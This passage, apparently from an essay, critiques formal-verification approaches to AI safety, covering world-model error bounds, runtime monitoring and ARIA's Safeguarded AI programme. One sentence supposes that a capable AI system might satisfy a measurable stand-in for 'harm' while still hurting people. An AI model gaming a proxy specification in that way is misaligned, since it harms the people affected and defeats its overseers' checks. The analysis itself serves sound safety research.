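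The proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will behave safely in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose a system makes one decision per second for a year, or about 31.5 million decisions, and the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong each time. The formula then guarantees only a 97% probability of safety. To guarantee a yearly failure risk below one in a million, the model's chance of error at each step would have to be about 1 in 30 trillion.

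The remaining 3% is not the probability of a catastrophe, since most errors in the model would probably do no harm. But the proof gives no information about what happens when the model is wrong. A developer who reported a risk of "one in a million" based on the verifier alone would make the mistake that Ord and colleagues describe.

The specification can be wrong as well. "Harm" is hard to define formally, so engineers may use a measurable substitute, and a capable system may find actions that satisfy the substitute but still hurt people. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. And a proof about one company's system does not limit the risk from a rival's unverified system.

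Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because a system needs to understand only enough of the world to carry out one harmful plan, while a safety proof has to cover every harmful plan and accident.

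Their practical suggestions reduce the problem without solving it. Operators could monitor the running system for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup if they find any. They could also approve the system for short periods. In the example of one decision per second, a proof for one hour covers 3,600 steps, and the chance of a model error during that hour is at most about 4 in a million. But the total chance over a year is unchanged unless operators detect errors and correct the model between approvals.

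Dalrymple directs a programme on this approach at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA originally aimed for quantitative guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it did so because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration is a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from cyberattack. Such a proof could show that the firewall's software blocks every connection it should, but not how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe by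 another route.
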